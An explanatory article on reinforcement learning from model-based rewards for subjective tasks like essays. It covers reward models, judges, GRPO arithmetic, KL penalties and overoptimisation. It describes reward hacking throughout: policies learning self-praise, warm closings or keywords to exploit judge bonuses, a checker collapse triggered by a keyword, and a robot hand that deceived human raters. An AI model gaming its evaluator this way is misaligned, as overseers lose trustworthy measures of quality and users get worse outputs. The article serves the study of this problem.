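# Does reinforcement learning against a model's score improve quality or serve the evaluator's preferences?

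## Reinforcement learning when another model gives the score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can already write fluently. The score for a maths problem can come from an answer key, but essays, advice, summaries and captions have no answer key, so developers often have another model score each output.

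The policy is the model being trained. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training shifts those probabilities. The evaluator is the model that supplies the score. Training rewards the policy for high scores, but the evaluator may give high scores for things other than good writing.

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where x is the prompt, y the annotator's answer and π the policy. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of expert behaviour. Because the model learns by imitation, the result depends heavily on the quality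 of the demonstrations, and errors can compound once the model produces text unlike anything in them.

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The policy writes its own outputs, and training maximises the average reward r(x, y) over them. Jiang and colleagues show algebraically that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that is zero unless the policy's output exactly matches the annotator's answer. An essay better than the annotator's therefore gets no reward under supervised fine-tuning, while its reward under an evaluator's score depends on how the evaluator rates it.

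A policy trained with reinforcement learning can produce outputs that no annotator wrote. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count this among the method's advantages, along with the fact that people often find it easier to recognise good work than to produce it. But if nobody has written an output of that kind before, probably nobody has checked how the evaluator scores it.

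### Where the reward comes from

In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts approaches to this stage of training by what the model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form from examples, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and a third approach trains the model against a program.

The program gives a verifiable reward, meaning one that a fixed check determines. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the check for arithmetic looks only at the final answer, and the check for code runs the submitted code against tests. Two different solutions can therefore earn the same reward, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a sound derivation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where they argue that even an answer key is only a stand-in for what developers want.

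For an essay, the usual substitute has been a reward model. Annotators see two outputs for one prompt and pick the better. Developers then take a language model, add a layer with a single numerical output, and fit that number to the annotators' choices. The fitting rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

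Here r(A) is the score of output A. The predicted chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all the pairs.

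The formula assumes that every output has a place on one scale and that preferences follow that scale consistently, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, doubt that people's preferences fit these assumptions. Measured preferences may be circular, an annotator's taste may drift over a long labelling session, and economists disagree about whether different people's preferences can be added up at all. Suppose half the annotators always want a short answer and half always want a long one. Each answer wins half the time, so the fitted model gives both the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length.

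In practice, reward models match human preferences only loosely. Lambert and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2022 in which reward models agreed with people on roughly 60 to 75% of comparisons, where random guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from annotators disagreeing with each other, which no reward model could fix.

Preference labels can come from a language model instead of people. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, trace the practice to a 2022 project at Anthropic, where a language model supplied the labels for harmlessness and people supplied those for helpfulness. Developers can also skip fitting a reward model and have a language model, called a judge, evaluate outputs during training. The judge either rates one output, say out of ten, or compares two and picks the better. Some set-ups take the verdict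 from the judge's text, while others use the probability it assigns to the token for each possible verdict. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

A reward model learns from a fixed set of old comparisons, and the policy's outputs drift away from that set during training. Using a judge directly avoids this mismatch because the judge doesn't rely on such a set, although it still has tendencies from its earlier training.

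A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. For an essay on road pricing, the rubric might give three points for answering the strongest objection, two for using a real city as evidence and one for stating a position in the opening paragraph. An essay that meets only the first two criteria earns five of the six points. The criteria are explicit, but judging whether an essay "answers the strongest objection" is still subjective.

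When the output is an essay, a reward model, a judge and a judge with a rubric all give a subjective model-based reward, which is an evaluator's opinion that no fact or test can check. Wang and colleagues write r* for the objective developers have in mind, which nobody observes, and call the score used in training the proxy reward. Replacing human annotators with AI judges moves the proxy one step further from r*, because training then targets a model's approximation of what people value.

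### One training step on an essay

Many experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The earlier standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average score of a group of outputs instead. Researchers have since applied variants of GRPO to tasks whose outputs no program can check. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), for example, reports results on poetry and meeting summaries.

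Suppose the policy independently writes four essays for the prompt "Should cities charge drivers to enter the centre?" (Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question), and the evaluator scores each out of ten. To get each essay's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, here 7, from the essay's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, here about 1.87.

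| Essay | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | −1.07 |
| B | 6 | −1 | −0.53 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | +3 | +1.60 |

The update then makes the tokens of essay D more probable and those of A and B less probable, while C has no effect. A clipping rule limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update. Then the policy writes new essays on new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

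Every token in an essay gets the same advantage. If essay D has a fine opening and a muddled third paragraph, the update reinforces both, and only the average over many essays can separate them. The update also does not take into account why D scored 10. The same calculation moves the policy towards better argument if D argued better, or towards length if the evaluator gives extra marks for length and D was simply the longest.

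Dividing by the standard deviation can make small score differences count as much as large ones, which matters more for essays than for arithmetic. If the four scores were 6.8, 6.9, 7.0 and 7.3, the advantages would be the same as before, with a difference of three tenths of a point having the same effect as a difference of three points did. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this division as a bias in the method, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that when every output in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. This can happen with an answer key, but a reward model hardly ever returns exact ties. Four equally good essays will still get slightly different scores, and GRPO will turn those differences, whether they come from noise or the reward model's preferences, into advantages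 as large as those from widely spread scores.

Most recipes restrain the policy with a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. To compute it, we sample outputs from the current policy, divide the probability it gives each output by the probability the starting policy gave it, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. If the current policy's typical outputs are ten times as likely under it as under the starting policy, the divergence is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence; Shao and colleagues used 0.04.

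Jiang and colleagues give stability as the main reason for penalising movement away from the starting policy, while Shao and colleagues describe the penalty as the standard protection against optimising too hard against the reward model. The second reason bears directly on essays, because a reward model usually learns from outputs much like the starting policy's, and its scores are most trustworthy for similar outputs. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so a move towards clearer argument is penalised as much as an equally large move towards flattery.

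Some developers leave out the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), for instance, drops it to encourage exploration. That seems reasonable for maths problems, where the answer key is as reliable for strange solutions as for ordinary ones. An essay evaluator may not be as reliable for strange essays as for ordinary ones.

### What quality means when the task is subjective

One objection is that calling an evaluator biased assumes a standard of quality independent of its preferences. If no fact settles which of two essays is better, then perhaps "better" just means "preferred", and the evaluator's preference is as good as anyone's.

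Quality can be subjective, in the sense that no test decides it, without every opinion counting equally. People ask for an essay or advice for their own purposes, and the evaluator isn't one of them. Its score is a quick prediction of what somebody would think, and it can be wrong.

The objection is right that a preference for style need not be a bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues in an appendix that style is crucial to conveying information and that people underrate its role. If readers, on reflection, also find the essay with headings more useful, then an evaluator should reward headings. Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on the standard used to judge it, and three standards are usable. The first is what the people served conclude after they have had time to read and think. The second is the verdict of a more careful evaluator, with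 more ability, time or information than the one that gives the reward. The third is a later outcome, such as whether the student passed or the advice worked.

Users' preferences, a stronger model's judgment and the results for users are all reasonable measures of quality, but they can favor different responses. Suppose tenants ask for a summary of a forty-page lease, and the policy can write three versions. The first is half a page in friendly, plain language, and tenants like it best after reading all three at leisure. The second takes two pages to list every obligation with its clause number. A stronger model with access to the whole lease ranks it first because the friendly version leaves things out. The third opens by bluntly telling the tenant to give notice by 1 March or pay for another year. Neither the tenants nor the stronger model rates it highly, but the tenants who receive it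 are the ones who give notice on time.

Casper and colleagues describe a difference between "what is good and what is evaluated positively", and they give examples from human evaluation. In a 2022 study they cite, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also describe a robotic hand trained with feedback from people who watched flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked to them just like reaching for it. Anyone who measured whether the hand held the object would have caught this immediately.

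Experimenters need a stand-in for quality that the policy never trains on, which they call the gold reward. Most use scores from a more careful evaluator, commonly a larger model, because such a model can score thousands of outputs at every stage of training and apply the same instructions each time. Panels of people cost money, and outcomes can take months to arrive and depend on many things besides the output.

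The drawback of these experiments is that they measure how far two evaluators agree. Both may have learned from much the same text and similar preference labels, so they may share faults. If both overrate confident prose, a policy that learns to sound confident will score higher with both, which will look like an improvement. *SoftmaxGRPO* reports 68.0 on its poetry test against 54.6 for the next-best method. A gain of that size is hard to interpret without knowing who or what did the marking, though the paper does add checks across judges and against blind human ratings. When the proxy reward rises and the gold reward falls, that is fairly good evidence that the policy has learned something peculiar to its own evaluator. When both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that both evaluators share.

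## How a bias in the score becomes a habit of the policy

Suppose a judge gives an essay 0.7 out of 1. Some of that number reflects how good the essay is. Some may come from a feature that the judge favours for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a friendly closing line. The rest is chance, since the same judge might give the same essay 0.65 on another run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

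score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias depends on what is in the output, so essays with the friendly closing line consistently get extra marks, while the noise follows no such pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as a period of training in which the average bias term rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. By this definition, a policy that learns both to argue better and to add friendly closing lines isn't reward hacking, even though part of the increase in its score comes from the bias.

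### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose the closing line adds 0.05 to the score and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, four times as large. If we compare ten essays that have the line with ten equally good essays that don't, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of about 0.09, so the bonus is too small to detect reliably. With a thousand essays of each kind, the standard error is about 0.009, and the bonus is more than five times that. Training never makes this comparison explicitly, but its updates average out the noise in a similar way. A lucky score makes everything in that essay more probable, and a later unlucky score for a similar essay undoes the change, while the bonus always pushes the policy toward the closing line.

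Arithmetic is useful for testing this because a program can compute the right answer, and researchers can then corrupt the checker on purpose. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker randomly accepted 20% of wrong answers or rejected half of the right ones, the models learned more slowly but reached nearly the same final accuracy.

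Consistent errors in the policy's favour did much more damage. In some runs the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model put the word at the start, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the keyword was "python", the model began to write code-like text that ended with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

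The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen. Random errors stay equally common throughout training, but a consistent error becomes more common as the policy learns to trigger it. In a run where the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left the policy little to learn from. Egashira and colleagues found that one error pattern led to collapse while another, with a higher error rate, led only to a plateau.

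### What one update does with a small bonus

Suppose the policy writes eight outputs for one prompt, all with a true quality of 0.6, and two of them have the friendly closing line. The table compares a bonus of 0.05 for that line with a bonus of 0.5, leaving out noise.

| Bonus | Score with the line | Score without | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
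| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.6125 | 0.0217 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.217 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The advantages are identical because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus. If a share p of the group has the feature, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for outputs with it and −√(p/(1 − p)) for outputs without it. If only one output in eight had the line, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare feature is reinforced more strongly when it appears. In groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

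Without the division, the advantages would be +0.0375 and −0.0125 for the small bonus and ten times those values for the large one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division on a task scored by a reward model. This improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare models' answers, and made the outputs more varied.

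Eight outputs of exactly equal quality are an extreme case. Suppose instead that true quality varies within the group with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a quarter of the outputs have the line regardless of quality. The bonus of 0.05 then creates a gap of about 0.5 in average advantage between outputs with the line and those without, and the bonus of 0.5 creates a gap of about 2.1. The size of the bonus matters here, although a bonus ten times as large makes the gap only about four times as wide. If the outputs become more alike later in training, so that the standard deviation of quality is only 0.02, the 0.05 bonus creates a gap of about 1.7. A bias that had little influence early on can therefore dominate the updates once the policy has made the easy improvements.

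### Where training would settle

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy works against all this. For a single prompt, we can work out exactly where the two forces balance. Write π₀ for the starting policy and r(y) for the score of output y. Moving a little probability from output y′ to output y raises the average reward in proportion to r(y) − r(y′). It raises the penalty in proportion to

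β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))]

At the best possible policy no such move helps, so these two quantities must be equal for every pair of outputs. That means r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every output, and rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take two outputs of equal quality, one of which has a feature that earns a bonus b. Dividing one probability by the other cancels both Z and the shared quality, so training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(b/β).

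Suppose 2% of the starting policy's outputs end with the friendly line, which is odds of 1 to 49, and that these outputs are as good as the rest. With b = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the odds grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and the share of outputs with the line rises from 2% to 75%. With β = 0.05, the factor is only about 2.7, and the share rises to about 5%. If β stayed at 0.05 but the bonus were 0.5, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000, and 99.8% of outputs would end with the line.

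The formula also covers features that make the output worse. If the closing line lowers true quality by 0.03, the net gain in score is 0.02, and at β = 0.01 the line still goes from appearing in 2% of outputs to 13%. Training won't favor a feature that an output either has or lacks if it lowers quality by more than b. Length is more dangerous, because when an evaluator adds a little to the score for every extra paragraph, the total bonus has no such limit.

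The size of the bonus matters a great deal in the formula but made no difference in the GRPO table, because the formula weighs the penalty against raw scores and GRPO weighs it against standardised ones. In the eight-output example, the gap between the two advantages is 2.31 whatever the bonus. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty would balance that gap only after the natural log of the odds of an output having the line had risen by 58, by which point practically every output would have it. Noise and real differences in quality shrink the gap, so the penalty limits the bias more in practice than this example suggests. But a developer who picks β by comparing it with the raw scores will overestimate the protection it gives.

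The formula also implies that two outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds, so training would never favour a hack over an equally rewarded honest answer. Actual training takes small steps on one network that handles every prompt, and it doesn't preserve those odds. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured the departure in a model small enough to compute the probability of every answer. The model learned 64 single-digit multiplications from a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, and under GRPO with groups of eight it rose by 66 percentage points.

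This happens because training on every problem updates the same weights. When the checker accepts the wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more probable on all of them, and a rejection has the opposite effect. The effect of sharing a wrong answer across problems disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model. They also compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors. At one learning rate, accuracy was 38 points higher when the repair removed the shared wrong answer than when it removed scattered ones.

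The model had only about 100,000 parameters, the researchers had planted the wrong answers, and the direction of the drift depended partly on the learning rate. Still, the mechanism seems relevant to judges. A judge that favours friendly closing lines probably favours them on nearly every prompt, so training on other prompts would do little to undo a habit learned from one.

### Planting a known bias in a judge

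Researchers can rarely observe the bias term directly in a real run, because judges have many overlapping biases and nobody observes true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which they deliberately add biases to the reward. One judge scores each output against a rubric. Another checks only whether the output has a chosen feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if it does. The policy trains on the total, and the rubric score alone stands in for quality.

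The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained with GRPO, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. On each dataset the researchers tried four biases, one per run:

- particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench
- a warm tone, with polite or reassuring closings
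- self-praise, such as a closing note on how well the answer meets the request
- a fixed three-part layout

In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The policy never learned the warm tone on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench.

To date the start of hacking, the researchers looked for the earliest step at which both the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring outputs passed set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common answer. (They also used these dates to grade an agent that searches training logs for hacking.)

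| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

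The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to occur in good outputs during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of the feature among good outputs, those with a rubric score above 0.5, by its odds among the others. If a feature appeared in 20% of the good outputs and 10% of the others, the ratio would be 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in the others.

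Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Wang, Hao and colleagues call this discoverability. In their explanation, each update reinforces whole outputs, so a phrase that tends to occur in good answers becomes more common along with them, before the bonus has had much effect. Self-praise occurred mostly in weaker answers, so the quality part of the reward discouraged it.

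That explanation is plausible, but six runs can't distinguish it from a simpler one, that the feature hardly ever appears. A bonus of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 should outweigh most differences in quality as soon as the feature appears in a group, but rarity could delay that for 400 steps. A feature in one output per thousand appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, and the policy learns nothing about the bonus from a group without the feature. The researchers suggest rarity as the reason two of the settings never led to hacking.

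Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout on VerInstruct was the exception. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with the particular words, in 98.7% of attempts with the warm tone and in 95% with self-praise, but in only 66% with the layout. They use the term exploitability for how fast a policy can make use of a bias after finding it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues similarly argue that policies take up surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

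The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. The layout reached 20% frequency at step 171 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 169 with a bonus of 1.0, and both times it took about 140 more steps to reach 30%. The phrase on HealthBench was more sensitive to bonus size, reaching 20% at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest. These results roughly fit the standardisation arithmetic, in which a much larger bonus gives at most a moderately larger push.

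The researchers then tested the policies trained on VerInstruct with IFBench, a benchmark that measures instruction following, and the other policies with HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Reward without added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Fixed layout | 27.3 | – |
| Warm tone | – | 43.2 |

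Every policy that learned to exploit a bias did worse than the one trained without it, and the self-praise policies lost the most, 9.6 and 11.3 points. On HealthBench, though, the policies that picked up the phrase or the warm tone still finished slightly above the untrained model, so training had helped them, but less than it could have. Some of the damage doesn't show up on Arena-Hard, a more general benchmark, where the self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without added bias. The researchers suspect that the habits happened to suit the model that judges Arena-Hard.

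CHERRL is good evidence that a policy will find and exploit a consistent bonus without anyone pointing it out, but weaker evidence about the biases judges already have. Those biases are probably much smaller than 0.5, and even the smallest bonus tested was 0.3. They may also work differently. CHERRL adds its bonus to the rubric score, whereas an existing bias toward self-praise might lead a judge to mark unmet criteria as met, so the bias could not be cleanly separated from the judge's assessment of quality.

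The rubric score presumably has its own biases. Two of the researchers compared it with their own marks at 24 points in training and found an average difference of 0.095. That is close enough to detect a bonus of 0.5, but a consistent bias of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. All the runs also used one small policy and tested one bias at a time.

### Why almost any score can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an imperfect score is still safe to maximise. They call a proxy reward and the true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower true quality.

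They proved that this safety is almost unattainable. If we consider all policies that choose their outputs with some probability, as language models do, then an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. An evaluator can fail this test even if it ranks every single output correctly. Take three essays for one prompt:

| Essay | True quality | Evaluator's score |
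|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A policy that writes A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time averages 0.63 in both quality and score. A policy that always writes B averages 0.60 in quality and 0.70 in score, so moving from the mixture to B raises the score and lowers the quality. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to get the relative sizes of all the quality gaps right, as well as the order. A bonus for friendly closing lines doesn't meet this condition, because a bias term meets it only if it is the same for every output to a prompt or exactly proportional to quality.

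Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds even among policies that already score close to the maximum. A proxy can leave things out safely if there are only finitely many policies to choose from. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no plan that scores higher on those two rooms is worse overall. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. But a language model's probabilities can take any value, so this exception is of little use for language models.

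The definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it misorders a single pair of policies, even if training would never come near either of them, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test. The proxy reward has to correlate with the true reward on what a base policy does, and a policy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy did. If we take the benchmark scores as true reward and the untrained model as the base policy, four of the six CHERRL runs would count as hacking and the two mildest on HealthBench would not.

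The theorem does rule out repairing an evaluator until its score is safe to maximise without limit. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, and should check a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

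## How far the score can be pushed before quality falls

If no evaluator's score is safe to maximise without limit, developers need to know how far they can push a score before quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human annotators. Much later work, including most of the experiments below, uses the same design.

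### A model in place of the annotators

The gold reward came from a model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used this gold model to score 100,000 pairs of outputs and labelled the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

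They optimised against the small model's score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization and no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which involves no training. The policy generates n outputs, and the one the small model scores highest is selected. With both methods the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The stage where the two scores move in opposite directions is called overoptimisation.

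One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small model with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small model and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 with the small model and −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.95 and 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge even with the gold model, though few people would prefer it. Scores on single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

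### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, they found that the average gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first and β how quickly the improvement runs out.

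For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice that distance.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at βd*. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, which is at d = e × d*, or about 2.72 times the peak distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The policy is then no better than it was before training, although its score from the small model may be the highest of the run.

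Substituting the peak back into each formula removes both constants, so every curve of one type has the same shape:

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

In reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak distance loses 15% of the possible gain, while going to twice the peak distance loses 39%. A developer unsure where the peak is should therefore probably stop early.

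The best-of-n formula passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for n up to 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, so the test extended the range from about 6 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural) to about 10. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, so its figures for short distances are less reliable. Distances also aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

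Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times helped much less than training on 8,000 different ones. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

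Random error in the score can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and quality has twice the standard deviation of the noise. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in the score, so on average 80% of any increase in score is a real increase in quality. Some outputs chosen for their high scores were just lucky, but average quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length has stopped helping.

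### How many labels a given gain requires

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model of the problem. Imagine a huge pool of possible responses, each with a quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which somebody picked without knowing the responses' quality or which prompt would come up. The starting policy chooses among relevant responses with no regard to quality. If a trained policy may move at most K nats from it, the average gain in quality satisfies

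gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where "min" takes the smaller of the two quantities. So there are two separate limits, one from the distance and one from the labels, and the proof handles them one at a time.

Distance limits improvement because good responses are rare. Under a bell curve, the share of responses at least z standard deviations above average is roughly exp(−z²/2). A policy that produces only those responses must make them about exp(z²/2) times as likely as before, which takes a distance of about z²/2 nats. With K nats, it can reach about z = √(2K). This argument is rough, and the actual proof instead uses an inequality that holds for every policy within K nats.

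The limit from labels comes from counting the responses they cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even if the labels revealed the exact quality of every compared response, the policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers prompts for which no compared response beats the average.

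If p = 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons, 2pM is 2,000 and the labels limit the gain to about 3.9σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons the limit is about 4.45σ, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by 14%. A limit of 5σ would take about 13 million. A developer can use the same arithmetic to find the largest useful distance, which is about 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons, since moving further can't raise the limit.

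The bound holds however the policy uses the labels, with or without a reward model, and whether or not the labels contain random mistakes. Aouad and colleagues also show that it is nearly the best possible. If annotators compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, the labels reveal the ranking of the whole set. For large budgets, a policy can then get within a factor of √2 of the bound.

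To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached when choosing from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The curve a + b√(log M) accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks across the three model sizes. When they added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, it accounted for about 95 to 96%.

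This is good evidence that returns to labelling diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the formula itself. With the smallest reward model, a curve in log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Because a and b were free parameters, the test checked the shape of the relationship but not the height of the bound. The experiments used best-of-n and a calculated version of the ideal KL-penalised policy, with no reinforcement learning or human labels.

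In this model, the labels limit how much a policy can gain by exploring beyond the outputs that annotators compared. A policy may produce an essay better than any in the preference data, but unless the labels help the evaluator recognise its quality, training has no basis for favouring it over an equally unfamiliar mediocre essay.

The figures of 3.9σ and 4.45σ shouldn't be taken literally. Real essays aren't independent draws, so comparing two essays on road pricing gives information about thousands of similar ones, and a reward model built from a language model has already learned a good deal about writing before it is trained on any labels. But the reward models in the experiment had these advantages too, and their gains still grew very slowly with M.

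The bound levels off as distance increases, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues fall. The difference probably comes from the evaluator. An ideal evaluator would give unfamiliar outputs an average score, so training would not push the policy toward them. An actual reward model extrapolates and may give some of them very high scores.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

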